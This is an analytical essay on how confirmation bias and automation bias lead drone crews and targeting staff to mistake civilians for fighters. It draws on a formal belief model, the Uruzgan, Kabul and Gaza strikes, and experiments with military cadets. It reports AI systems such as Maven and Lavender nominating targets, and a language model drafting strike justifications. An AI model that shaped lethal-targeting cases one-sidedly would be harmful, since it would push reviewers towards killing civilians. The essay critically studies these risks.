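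Rabin and Schrag point out that people shown the blurred pictures failed to learn from better evidence, which is different from counting that evidence as support for what they already believed. An observer who only failed to learn would be as sure after three hours as after ten minutes. To explain how an observer could become surer, they built a mathematical model of someone who misreads what he sees.

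### When misreading outruns the evidence

Their observer has to decide between two possibilities, such as whether the people in a convoy are fighters or travellers. Evidence reaches him as separate signals, each of which points to the truth with probability θ (theta), greater than a half. He always reads a signal correctly if it agrees with what he currently believes. If it disagrees, there is a probability q that he misreads it as agreeing. He doesn't know he does this, and he otherwise reasons perfectly.

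Suppose he believes that the people are fighters when they are really travellers. A signal can seem to support him in two ways. It may really point to fighters, which happens with probability 1 − θ. Or it may point to travellers, with probability θ, and he may misread it, with probability q. Apparent support therefore arrives with probability

s = (1 − θ) + qθ

If s is more than a half, he sees more support than contradiction for a false belief, and longer watching will on average make him surer of it. That happens when

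q > 1 − 1/(2θ)

With θ at 0.7, the threshold is about 0.29, so an observer who misreads three in ten of the signals that contradict his belief will tend to get further from the truth as he watches. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured θ or q for a drone crew. The formula also shows that when the video is worse, it takes less bias for watching to do harm. The threshold drops to 0.17 if θ is 0.6 and rises to 0.44 if θ is 0.9.

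Now suppose he misreads half of the contrary signals, so that q is 0.5 and s is 0.65. The false belief's lead grows by one signal with each apparent confirmation and shrinks by one with each contradiction he recognises. He returns to even odds only if the lead falls to zero. For a lead of m signals, Rabin and Schrag give the chance that this ever happens, even with unlimited watching, as ((1 − s)/s)^m.

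| Lead of the false belief | How sure he is of it | Chance that he ever returns to even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 signal | 70% | 54% |
| 2 signals | 84% | 29% |
| 3 signals | 93% | 16% |
| 5 signals | 99% | 4.5% |

An unbiased observer who started with the same five-signal lead would be certain to return to even odds, after an average of only 12 or 13 more signals.

An observer's initial belief strongly affects his chance of settling on the wrong answer. Rabin and Schrag work out a case in which θ is 0.75 and q is 0.5. An observer who starts with an open mind has a 13 per cent chance of becoming permanently convinced of the wrong answer, compared with 48 per cent for one who starts 75 per cent sure of it. The Predator crew's position resembled the second observer's, since they had heard the JTAC's suspicions before they found the vehicles.

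The model also suggests how much an outsider should trust such an observer. With θ at 0.7 and q at 0.5, apparent support arrives 85 per cent of the time when his belief is true and 65 per cent of the time when it is false. Each piece of support should multiply the odds that he is right by about 1.3, but he multiplies them by 2.3 because he thinks he is reading the signals accurately. A contradiction that he admits to should still divide the odds by 2.3, since he never mistakes support for contradiction. It therefore takes about three of his confirmations to cancel one admitted contradiction. On these figures, if a crew expects fighters, a report that doesn't fit deserves much more attention than another sighting of the expected kind.

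In extreme cases, an outsider who knows about the observer's bias should believe the opposite of what the observer believes. Suppose θ is 0.75, q is 0.95, and the observer has counted four signals for his belief and three against. He will put the odds at three to one in his favour, but the outsider would think him more likely wrong than right. Rabin and Schrag stress that this particular case is rare, with a probability of just over 0.5 per cent. But with weaker evidence and less bias (θ at 0.6 and q at 0.5), there is a 27 per cent chance that after 50 signals he will hold a belief that the outsider would reject. Rabin and Schrag also prove that if he starts with an open mind, the answer he favours is right more often than not, even though he is too confident in it.

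The model may understate the danger because it keeps q fixed, although Rabin and Schrag expect people to misread more as they become surer, which would make errors harder to correct. It may also overstate the danger, because it assumes that the observer turns contrary evidence into support, whereas real people often just overlook it. Rabin and Schrag say that overlooking would lead to similar results, but it would have to happen more often. If the observer only misses contrary signals, the false belief grows stronger on average only when q is above 2 − 1/θ, double the earlier threshold. With θ at 0.7, he would have to miss more than 57 per cent of the evidence against his belief. On this reckoning, the Predator crew damaged their own judgement more when they turned a scuffle into a report of human shields than when they simply overlooked something.

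### Why ten viewers are not ten witnesses

Rabin and Schrag assume that the signals are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make an error in the next more likely. Successive views in a video are rarely independent. If a rolled blanket looks like a rifle at one moment, it will probably still look like one a minute later, so an observer who treats the second view as new evidence counts the same resemblance twice.

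An observer who treats repeated looks as independent evidence can become far too confident, even if he reads each image without bias. Suppose he starts at even odds, each look is right 70 per cent of the time, and ten looks in a row suggest a rifle. The odds in favour of a rifle would be about 4,800 to 1 if the looks were independent, but only 7 to 3 if they were one look repeated ten times.

The same problem arises when several people watch one video. Imagine that n people estimate something, such as the number of passengers in a truck, and that their errors have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ (rho) with one another. A ρ of 0 means that their errors are unrelated, and a ρ of 1 means that they all make the same error. The variance of their average is

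σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent estimates the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ten people watch and ρ is 0.8, they are worth 10/8.2, or about 1.2, independent observers. A hundred people would be worth about 1.25, which is the limit however many watch. If ρ were 0.2, ten people would be worth 3.6. These inputs are again only illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation among the people who watched the convoy. The formula applies strictly to averages and is a rougher guide when people are judging whether a shape is a rifle. But it explains why extra analysts at Hurlburt Field could do so little to make up for a poor picture.

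Shared beliefs may matter as much as the shared video. If everyone in a group has learned that prayer comes before an attack, averaging their opinions can't remove the resulting error. Chat and radio can make their errors even more alike, because people hear one another's guesses before making up their own minds. Disagreement within such a group is more informative than agreement. When two people watch the same video and only one sees a child, at least one of them is wrong, and everyone relying on them has a reason to look again.

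### When more watching helps

Bernstein and colleagues repeated the blurred-picture experiment but let the pictures become clear. They used 48 line drawings of common objects and tested 16 adults and 48 children aged three to five. Half of the drawings began very degraded and half moderately degraded, and the total viewing time was the same for both. They degraded the drawings in four ways: blurring, shrinking, cropping and adding visual noise.

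Starting with a more degraded picture delayed recognition in every age group and with every kind of degradation. But by the end, adults had identified 98.6 per cent of the objects and three-year-olds 82.9 per cent. Bruner and Potter, by contrast, had stopped the projector before the picture was clear. The two experiments suggest that people recover from a bad first view if the picture eventually becomes good enough, but may stay wrong if it never does.

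Rabin and Schrag's model is consistent with this. An observer who starts with an open mind and misreads half of the signals that contradict his current belief (q = 0.5) ends up permanently wrong 34 per cent of the time if each signal has a 60 per cent chance of being correct (θ = 0.6), but only 2 per cent of the time if that chance is 90 per cent (θ = 0.9). If his bias is below the threshold, he eventually reaches the truth, though he may need a very large number of signals. A crew with a few hours may not get that many, so even a mild bias could leave them wrong when somebody has to decide.

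The kind of question also matters. Rabin and Schrag cite a 1988 study by Gideon Keren, who found no confirmation bias in simple visual tasks and concluded that the bias depends on a need for interpretation. Deciding whether a warm blur is a rifle takes a lot of interpretation, but a screener needs very little to tell whether a vehicle has passed a road junction. This may be why longer watching helped the primary screener at Hurlburt Field see that the convoy was leaving.

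The junctions also helped her because flanking fighters would have behaved differently there from ordinary travellers. An observer can learn more from an hour of watching for such differences than from a night of watching men in coats, who would look much the same whether they were fighters or shopkeepers.

Time can also help. Klayman and Ha report that people test their ideas more widely when they have enough opportunities to do so and nobody is pressing them for a quick answer. The Uruzgan crew had plenty of opportunities, but they were also worrying about soldiers who might come under attack.

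### From students to trained crews

Almost all of these experiments used students or children, who had no training in the task and nothing to lose by being wrong. The blurred pictures showed single scenes or objects, while a drone crew watches people move and can point the camera elsewhere. These differences could make a crew more accurate than a student. Training ought to raise θ, since someone who has watched thousands of hours of infrared video should know what a rifle looks like on it. But training can also give a crew a ready-made explanation of what the figures are doing.

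There is some evidence that experience and high stakes don't remove the problem. Rabin and Schrag cite research in which professional counsellors tended to confirm their first impressions of clients, and a 1977 experiment in which playing for money did not reduce overconfidence. In *Learning and Confirmation Bias*, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018) combined a learning model with a new experiment and concluded that first impressions have a significant economic effect in the market for financial advice. None of this research involved video, but it makes it harder to dismiss the bias as limited to students in a laboratory.

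The evidence about intelligence analysts is less direct. In *Strategic Deception, Counterdeception*, Heuer reports discussing laboratory findings about perception and judgement with experienced analysts on training courses, who broadly agreed that the same processes affected their work. He also repeated several of the experiments with groups of analysts and got the same results, but he describes these as small, informal classroom demonstrations and doesn't report the figures. Analysts' agreement that they are prone to bias is useful testimony, but it can't show how often bias causes them to make mistakes.

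Their working conditions could give rise to the bias. Heuer's chapter *Perception* argues that intelligence analysts work in the circumstances that make accurate perception most difficult. National Intelligence University's *In the Face of Ambiguity* (2023), a study of 26 analysts, found that those who use imagery for basic military intelligence face ambiguity throughout their work, even though commanders expect their products to be accurate enough for targeting. Those analysts don't do the same job as screeners watching a live feed, and the study didn't measure how they resolve the ambiguity.

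A direct test, modelled on Darley and Gross, would show trained screeners and drone crews the same footage of a convoy after telling some of them that it probably belonged to the Taliban and others that it was probably a group of travellers. Some would watch for ten minutes and others for three hours. If the extra time brought the two briefing groups' judgments closer together, that would show that trained observers can correct a bad briefing by watching longer. If it drove their judgments further apart, the Uruzgan crew's growing confidence would look normal for competent people in their position. None of these studies, including the most recent one, from National Intelligence University, tested this with trained observers. The laboratory evidence therefore makes it plausible that watching hardened the crew's belief, but it can't show how large the effect was or how often it happens to other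 crews.

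## Has the same error recurred, and how common is it?

On 29 August 2021, US drones followed a white Toyota Corolla around Kabul for about eight hours. One of them fired a missile at the car and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker for Nutrition and Education International, a California charity. Unlike McHale's published findings on Uruzgan, the official inquiry into the Kabul strike named confirmation bias as one of the causes.

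### How a day's errands came to look like an attack

The United States was evacuating people through Kabul's airport, where three days earlier a bombing had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans. The Americans attributed it to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, and expected another. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of US Central Command, gave a timeline of what followed at a briefing on 17 September (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, leaders at the airport and the strike cell, a Central Command team in Qatar, received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats. A white Corolla came up repeatedly as a key part of the next attack. Intelligence also pointed to a compound that ISIS-K planners were supposedly using, and on the morning of 29 August as many as six Reapers, armed drones larger than the Predator, were watching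 it.

At 08:52 a white Corolla pulled up there. Two men got out, met a third and took a bag from him. When the car left, the drones followed it.

The Corolla is the most common car in Afghanistan, so the description fitted many drivers. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* adds that the model often features in threat reports from Kabul. The combination of the car and the compound singled Ahmadi out, but the compound was doubtful evidence too. McKenzie insisted that ISIS-K was using it, because rockets were launched from there at the airport less than a day later. But Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general who led the later inquiry, thought the mistake was probably in connecting the intelligence to "that house and that car". Even if McKenzie was right, someone who stopped there for a few minutes wasn't necessarily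 a member of ISIS-K.

Once the strike cell suspected the driver, Ahmadi, his errands seemed to confirm the suspicion. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Said told reporters that Ahmadi's bag was a computer bag, as the airport bomber's had been. Just Security reports that Ahmadi had got his bag from his boss.

At 11:19 the men unloaded bags and jugs from the boot outside an office. At about the same time, US forces learned from "a sensitive intelligence collection" that an ISIS-K cell leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies. There were 60 reports in 36 hours, which is one every 36 minutes, or about 13 in an eight-hour watch if they arrived evenly. A car making one stop after another was quite likely to do something that fit one of them, though the match must have looked impressive. McKenzie acknowledged that some of the intelligence conflicted with the drone observations, but he didn't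 describe it. There was a similar coincidence with the Uruzgan convoy, when the Taliban's radio talk about stopping movement seemed to fit a turn in the road.

In the afternoon, drone video showed men loading the boot with what the strike cell took to be explosives. They were containers of water that Ahmadi had filled to take home because his supply there was unreliable.

In January 2023 the New York Times reported on 66 redacted pages of Central Command's investigation, which it had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. As Common Dreams summarises them, analysts concluded that a package contained explosives because of its "careful handling and size", and that the driver's "erratic route" meant he was trying to evade surveillance. But people also handle heavy containers of water carefully, and a driver who picks up passengers, stops at an office and drops everyone off will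 take an irregular route.

The office may have been the best clue to who the driver was. By McKenzie's timings, the Corolla was there from 09:35 to 11:22 and again from 14:00 to 15:47, a total of more than three and a half of the eight hours. McKenzie said that "we now know" the building included an office of Nutrition and Education International. The strike cell had most of the day to find out whose building it was, and apparently never did. Knowing that it was an aid office would have given the people watching a strong reason to reconsider the jugs and bags, though it wouldn't have proved that the driver was innocent.

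At 16:51 Ahmadi reached his family's home, about three kilometres from the airport and closer to it than he had been all day. The strike cell took a man who walked up to the car for an accomplice, but he was Ahmadi's cousin and had worked as a contractor for the US military. The missile hit two minutes after the car arrived. McKenzie said the strike cell had chosen that moment because the car was stationary, which would reduce the risk to civilians. According to The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike*, Ahmadi's children were running out to greet him.

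The fireball was much bigger than a Hellfire missile should have produced, and officials took this as further evidence that the car held explosives. Central Command later concluded that the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car.

### What the inquiries found

Said had 45 days to investigate and interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved. The full report is secret. The one-page public summary, the Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (CIVCAS means civilian casualties), blames "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" and finds no violation of law, including the law of war. Said accepted that everyone involved had genuinely believed the car was an imminent threat, and he recommended changes to procedure.

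He names confirmation bias in his summary but doesn't demonstrate it. Outsiders can read in the Uruzgan transcript how the crew accepted one report and argued with another. Nobody has published anything comparable for Kabul, so it's hard to tell how often the strike cell dismissed contrary evidence and how often it reasoned sensibly from a false starting point. Someone who had good reason to be almost certain that the car belonged to a bomber would also have suspected the jugs. The wording in the redacted pages is better evidence of bias than the summary, because it shows that analysts treated the way someone carried a package as evidence of what was in it.

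The communication failures are easier to identify. Said found that the teams operating the drones could add context for the strike cell only through a secure chat. The CIA was also following the car with its own drone. According to Common Dreams, the New York Times confirmed that this drone had detected children, possibly in the car, moments before impact. The CIA's analysts were in a different place from the strike cell, and their information arrived too late.

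The strike cell's video also showed a child in the courtyard two minutes before the launch. Said called this "100 percent not obvious" to anyone who wasn't looking for it. He later told the New York Times that by nine seconds before the launch, the video showed two children and four adults, though he thought they would have been easy to miss as well. Just Security asks why no one present was trained to look for children, given how often American air strikes had killed them.

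The timing partly excuses the people watching. The strike cell had followed the Corolla for eight hours, but the car had only just arrived, so they had about two minutes to look at the place where the missile would explode. The cell had learned a lot about where the car went, but nothing about who would come out of the house.

Its analysts learned of the deaths quickly. The redacted pages show that they reported possible civilian deaths within minutes, and within three hours had assessed that at least three children were dead. Military officials at first said there were "no indications" of civilian casualties. Central Command acknowledged the possibility about six hours after the strike, but on 1 September General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was still calling it a "righteous strike". McKenzie admitted the mistake more than two weeks later. Common Dreams says that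 officials lied. The pages do show that reports of dead children existed very early, but a strike can kill children and still hit a real bomber, so those reports didn't settle whether the car had been a threat. (JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report on failed Afghanistan drone* (2023) says that Central Command never completed this investigation, but McKenzie had announced its results in September 2021.)

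### Kabul beside Uruzgan

| | Uruzgan, 2010 | Kabul, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the first belief | Intercepted Taliban radio talk, headlights and local warnings | Reports of a white Corolla and a suspected ISIS-K compound |
| Length of the watch | More than three and a half hours | About eight hours |
| Ordinary things that looked hostile | Dawn prayer, warm clothing, unidentified objects | A computer bag, water containers, an irregular route |
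| Movement of the target | Away from the troops | Towards the airport at the end of the day |
| What the deciders could see | No video | Live video |
| Where the analysts were | Florida, linked to the Predator crew by chat | Support teams linked to the strike cell by chat; CIA analysts elsewhere |
| Signs of children | Screeners reported them three hours before the strike, and the crew weakened the reports | Visible about two minutes before launch; the strike cell missed them and the CIA's information came too late |

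In both cases, someone raised a suspicion before the cameras found the target, and the people watching then treated ordinary behaviour as support for it. The Predator crew in Uruzgan heard reports that children were present and disputed them. There is no public evidence that anyone in the Kabul strike cell heard such a report and rejected it, so that failure looks more like poor communication and a failure to search. A better link to the CIA might have saved Ahmadi's family, but a better link between the screeners and the Predator crew would only have delivered the same reports to men who already doubted them.

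The Kabul strike also weakens the argument that video would have helped the ground force commander at Uruzgan, who had none. The Kabul strike cell had video and more drones than were used at Uruzgan, but still mistook an aid worker for a bomber.

McKenzie stressed that it "was not a rushed strike". Later in the same briefing he said that the strike cell had been under extreme time pressure and didn't have the "luxury of time" to study the target's pattern of life, meaning his habits over days or weeks. Both statements may be true, because the strike came after eight hours of following the car, which is a long time but not long enough to learn the driver's routine.

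Said warned repeatedly against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from the Kabul strike, which he called "very unique", because typical counterterrorism strikes follow days of gathering information. His caution is reasonable, since Kabul doesn't show that those strikes go wrong equally often. But the conditions at Kabul were hardly unique. Micah Zenko, a political scientist who studies the drone programme, told The Intercept that after the airport bombing "everyone is primed to look for another car bomb". Uruzgan was also a strike in self-defence by people who feared an imminent attack and remembered recent casualties, and soldiers will often be in that position.

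### The aid convoy in Gaza

On the night of 1 April 2024, Israeli drone strikes killed seven people working for World Central Kitchen, a food charity, as they drove away from a delivery in Gaza. Australia, which lost a citizen in the attack, appointed Air Chief Marshal Mark Binskin to examine Israel's response. He couldn't compel anyone to speak to him, but he met the head of the Israeli investigation and saw 90 minutes of unedited drone video without sound. His findings appear in the Australian Government's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024).

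This time the first suspicion had a better basis. A local guard on one of the aid trucks fired his gun into the air, and the officer directing fire for the Israeli brigade thought Hamas was hijacking the convoy. When the trucks reached a warehouse, the drone's operators saw two to four gunmen among 15 to 20 people around the escort vehicles. As the group got into the vehicles to leave, an operator thought he saw one of the charity's drivers put a gun into his vehicle. According to Michigan Public (2024), the military later said the object was probably a bag.

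The gunmen drove off to the north in a different vehicle. The charity's three cars went west and then south along the coast, and the Israelis hit them one after another within about four minutes. Survivors of the first strike moved to the second car, and survivors of the second strike moved to the third car.

As in the other two cases, information that might have prevented the strike didn't reach the people who carried it out. The charity had given the Israeli authorities its vehicle details, route and staff photographs, but the brigade never received them. The Israeli office that coordinated aid was still exchanging messages with the charity about the gunmen, apparently after the attack had begun. The charity's logos were on the car roofs, but the drones' cameras couldn't pick them up in the dark.

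Binskin concluded that the Israelis had misidentified the target, an error "likely compounded by a level of confirmation bias". Such bias explains the mistaken sighting of a gun better than it explains the second and third strikes. The Israeli investigation found that those strikes broke the army's own procedures because nobody had identified the target afresh before firing.

Later interviews point to a different cause. Arab News' *Aid workers in Gaza killed by Israel due to guilt by association*, reporting a Guardian investigation, quotes Nochi Mendel, the reserve colonel who oversaw the strikes. He said that the aid workers "were not innocent because they were connected to Hamas", and that he would do the same again. If officers could target anyone who mixed with armed men, the decision came partly from a permissive rule, not just from misreading the video. Another officer guessed that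 90 per cent of qualified people in the same position would have done the same, which suggests that he didn't regard the decision as an aberration. An Israeli military prosecutor later decided against criminal charges.

### How often the military mistakes civilians for fighters

The US military has studied civilian casualties more broadly. A small team led from Harvard University, with the support of Generals Petraeus and McChrystal, wrote the U.S. Department of Defense's *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* (2010). The team visited Afghanistan twice in the spring of 2010 and believed its study was the first comprehensive one done during a continuing American military operation. Its lead analyst, Larry Lewis, later summarised several years of such work in Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013).

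Lewis describes two main ways soldiers kill civilians by accident. They may attack a real enemy and hit people nearby, or they may mistake civilians for the enemy. The military had worked hard to prevent the first, using precise weapons and software to predict damage. But Lewis, citing the 2010 study, writes that misidentification was the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. He writes that soldiers were often acting in self-defence against people whose behaviour seemed suspicious, as at Uruzgan.

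His finding shows that mistaken identity was common among the cases that went wrong, but not how many of those mistakes involved confirmation bias. His category includes an air strike on people digging beside a road, and a soldier at a checkpoint who shoots a driver for failing to stop and may have only seconds to decide. Uruzgan and Kabul belong to a much smaller group in which people watched for hours, which neither study counts separately.

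Another of Lewis's studies used classified data on air attacks in Afghanistan between mid-2010 and mid-2011. Common Dreams (2013) reports his finding that drone strikes were an order of magnitude more likely to cause civilian casualties than strikes by manned aircraft. This is surprising because drones can watch a target for longer. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of longer observation, since commanders may have used drones against different targets or in more difficult places. It also covers only one year and counts bystanders as well as people mistaken for fighters.

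There is clearer evidence that investigating one mistake didn't prevent the next. Lewis, quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*, describes a cycle in Afghanistan between 2006 and 2009 in which the military would investigate an incident, change its guidance and promise not to let it happen again, and then it would happen again. He thinks the 2010 study broke this cycle. According to his 2013 paper, casualties caused by the international force fell after commanders improved guidance and training from 2009 onwards, with no apparent harm to the mission or the troops' own safety. Because the frequency can change, a figure from one war or year may not apply to another.

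The records behind all these findings are patchy. Lewis writes that reliable numbers for Afghanistan existed only from 2009, the eighth year of the war. The 2010 study describes its data as ranging from "robust to mixed quality to nonexistent". According to Duck of Minerva (2014), Lewis also found that official American counts of civilians killed by drones were significantly lower than NGO counts.

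### Why known failures can't give a rate

Suppose that ten of the watchers' wrong suspicions end in strikes. If they correct ten others by watching, they correct half of their mistakes, but if they correct 990 others, they correct 99 per cent. The public would struggle to tell these cases apart, because armed forces seldom publish anything about a strike they called off.

F is also uncertain. Ahmadi died in a capital city full of journalists, who soon found his family, his employer and security-camera footage of his day. McKenzie had begun an investigation within 24 hours, so the military might have found its mistake without the journalists. But Zenko argues that it changed its account only because outsiders had investigated further. He estimates that the United States has carried out 350 to 400 such strikes in Pakistan for which the public has no documentary evidence. If outsiders discover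 only one wrongful strike in five, ten known cases would mean about 50 in total.

Some mistaken strikes may even be recorded as successes. Just Security raises the question of whether the military has taken exploding gas tanks in other strikes as proof that it had hit a bomb-maker. If nobody challenged the initial report, the people who carried out such a strike would have more reason to trust their judgement next time.

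Large collections of cases don't establish how common the error is. According to WNYC's *Military Documents Show U.S. Airstrikes Have Led to Thousands of Civilian Deaths*, the New York Times obtained more than 1,300 Pentagon reports of civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria from 2014 to 2018, many of which showed flawed intelligence and hasty targeting. These reports can show what goes wrong when civilians die, but each one exists because somebody thought that civilians had died, so we can't use them to work out how often similar surveillance ended without harm.

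According to a leaked document cited by The Intercept, nearly nine in ten people killed in air strikes during five months of one operation in Afghanistan were not the intended targets. This figure doesn't measure how often crews misidentified people, because it may include bystanders and nearby fighters as well as people the crew mistook for someone else.

Even a list of cancelled strikes would need to include the reasons. Binskin's report mentions two cancelled strikes from the night of the Gaza attack. The Israelis refused a request to hit the escort vehicles at the warehouse because the vehicles were too close to the aid trucks. They also gave up on striking the gunmen who had driven north, because there wasn't enough time before the men went indoors. Neither decision depended on anyone realising that the brigade might have misidentified the people it was watching, so neither would count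 towards C.

The US military may hold better data. The 2010 study set up a page on a classified network to collect incidents and near-incidents, and invited contributions. Near-incidents could include cases in which someone recognised civilians just in time, but outsiders can't see how many people contributed or whether they recorded what had changed their minds.

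## What changes when a machine supplies the first hypothesis?

The JTAC, not targeting software, first suspected the Uruzgan convoy, based on intercepted Taliban radio talk. Armed forces now also use software to propose people, vehicles and buildings as targets, and a human approves or rejects each proposal. Any conclusion about that arrangement drawn from Uruzgan is an inference from a single case.

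A machine nomination would presumably play the part that the radio talk played in 2010. The person taking the last look starts with a car already marked as hostile and looks for reasons to agree or disagree, instead of first asking who is in it. Starting from the software's answer would be sensible if it were almost always right, so a lot depends on how often the nominations are wrong and whether the reviewer can still notice when they are.

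### Trusting the output and misreading the video

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants, or failing to check it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish two kinds of mistake it produces. An error of commission is acting on bad advice from the machine. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine raised no alert. For example, a reviewer might not look for children because the software hadn't flagged any.

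Confirmation bias affects how a reviewer interprets other evidence once he suspects something, whether the suspicion came from software, a radio message or his own imagination. He might study the video for an hour and mistake bundles for rifles. Automation bias, by contrast, might lead him to trust the software and approve a strike without watching the video.

Automation bias and confirmation bias can add up. Suppose 90 per cent of the vehicles a system nominates as hostile are hostile, so the odds are nine to one. The reviewer then sees a family loading luggage, which in this example is 20 times more likely if the vehicle belongs to travellers than if it belongs to fighters. He should divide the odds by 20, which leaves a 31 per cent chance that the vehicle is hostile. Automation bias might lead him to treat the nomination as 99 per cent reliable, and confirmation bias might lead him to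 divide the odds by only two.

| How he treats the nomination | Chance of hostility if he reads the video correctly | Chance of hostility if he plays down the family |
|---|---|---|
| As 90% reliable | 31% | 82% |
| As 99% reliable | 83% | 98% |

Either bias alone leaves him more than 80 per cent sure of something that is probably false, and together they make him nearly certain of it. If he then reports that the video confirmed the nomination, his commander will wrongly think the two are independent sources.

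### What is different about software

The most obvious difference is scale. The main American system is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, which combines drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals and other data on one digital map. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), it could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and about 5,000 afterwards, or one every 17 seconds. The time spent on each target depends on how many people share the work, but nobody could give 5,000 targets a day the three and a half hours that the Predator crew gave one convoy.

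Software can also repeat one mistake across many people, whereas the JTAC's wrong guess affected one convoy. If the software has learned to treat a harmless habit as suspicious, it will nominate everyone with that habit, and reviewers trained to see the habit the same way will find them all suspicious too.

Software may also express a suspicion as a number, which sounds less like an opinion than the JTAC's statement that he was "pretty sure". In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview published by the German site netzpolitik.org in September 2026, the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock describes the Israeli system Lavender as giving each person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. She says the score signifies the probability of "membership in or closeness to" a militant group. A fighter's cousin or landlord may be close to a group without belonging to it. Even a score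 meant to measure membership alone would be a true probability only if, say, 80 of every 100 people who scored 80 turned out to be members. The army can also lower the score that makes someone a target. This adds the least certain cases, and a reviewer who sees only the finished list can't tell them from the rest.

The reviewer may not know why the software picked the target, or he may be given only reasons to strike it. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) describes Maven as using Claude, Anthropic's language model, to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. Even an accurate draft could do harm, because the reviewer would read the case for attacking before looking for a case against it. Holder thought that the people at Uruzgan had worked towards "enough to engage", and software that drafts justifications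 would do part of that work for the reviewer.

Finally, a reviewer may have nobody to question about a machine's score. The Predator pilot could have asked the JTAC what he had heard on the radio and what connected it to these vehicles, but a reviewer can find out what a score is based on only if the designers have provided a way to trace it. This difference is smaller than it seems, though, because the pilot never asked.

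### A thousand nominations

Suppose that software nominates 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and that reviewers approve all 900 correct nominations. A reviewer who judges each target independently catches 80 of the mistakes and approves the other 20, while a reviewer primed by the software's label catches only 20 and approves 80. These numbers are assumptions, since no armed force has published real ones.

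| Wrong nominations per 1,000 | Kind of look | Mistakes caught | Mistakes left | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Independent | 80 | 20 | 92% |
| 100 | Primed | 20 | 80 | 98% |
| 25 | Independent | 20 | 5 | 98% |

Without a human check, 10 per cent of the strikes would hit the wrong target. Either reviewer would count as a human in the loop, but the primed one reduces this only to 8.2 per cent, while the independent one reduces it to 2.2 per cent.

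The last row shows why a commander can't use a high approval rate to tell the two kinds of look apart. If his reviewers approve 98 per cent of nominations, he might have excellent software and careful reviewers who let five mistakes through, or worse software and reviewers who mostly agree with it and let 80 through. To know which, he would need to know how many nominations were wrong to begin with, which is what he relies on the reviewers to find out.

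The example overstates the benefit of independent review, because a more sceptical reviewer will probably also reject some real targets. If he rejected 5 per cent of the correct nominations, he would lose 45 of them, and his commander might notice those losses sooner than the 60 extra mistakes he had prevented.

### Experiments with advice from a machine

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under. The public sample came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. That study found that people with a little knowledge of AI were especially prone to rely on it too much, a pattern like the overconfidence of beginners.

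Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wingtips and tail. After five practice rounds, they saw ten partly obscured aircraft for seven or ten seconds each. After answering, they usually received advice and could change their answer. The researchers told them that the advice came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and that this adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested. Whether the advice was right varied at random.

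In the easier rounds, where people could work out the answer for themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Those rates appear to include trials in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues counted only trials with wrong advice, and adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, they estimated that the advice misled cadets 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent.

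The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than trust. This figure is doubtful because the analysis seems to include trials in which the cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Four of the nine versions of the task involved AI advice, so 236 cadets playing five easier rounds each should have produced about 524 trials with AI advice, and the analysis includes 516. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the adviser.

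Cadets were about as willing to switch for a human analyst as for an AI system. This supports the comparison with Uruzgan, since it suggests that a suspicion can be similarly persuasive whether it comes from a person or a machine. Cadets were nearly twice as willing to switch when they heard that the adviser had been thoroughly tested. In the experiment, the tested adviser was no more likely to be right, so the reassurance made cadets more willing to follow bad advice as well as good. Kahn and colleagues consider it good judgement to trust a tested adviser more, and outside the laboratory it often would be.

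The experiment's main limitation as evidence about the last look before a strike is that participants judged the aircraft before they saw the advice. It therefore measured how often people abandon an opinion they have already formed. Someone reviewing a nomination sees the machine's assessment first and may never form his own opinion. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, and nobody's life depended on the answers. Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

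Research outside the military gives some reason for optimism. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks from their own work. This suggests that much of the bias seen in experiments comes from people who have no reason to check the machine's answer. Targeting staff have a strong reason to check it, but they may not have the time.

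Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has approved 50 correct nominations in a row has good reason to expect the next to be correct, and may check it less carefully. More accurate software could therefore make reviewers less likely to catch its remaining mistakes.

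### What reviewers are known to do

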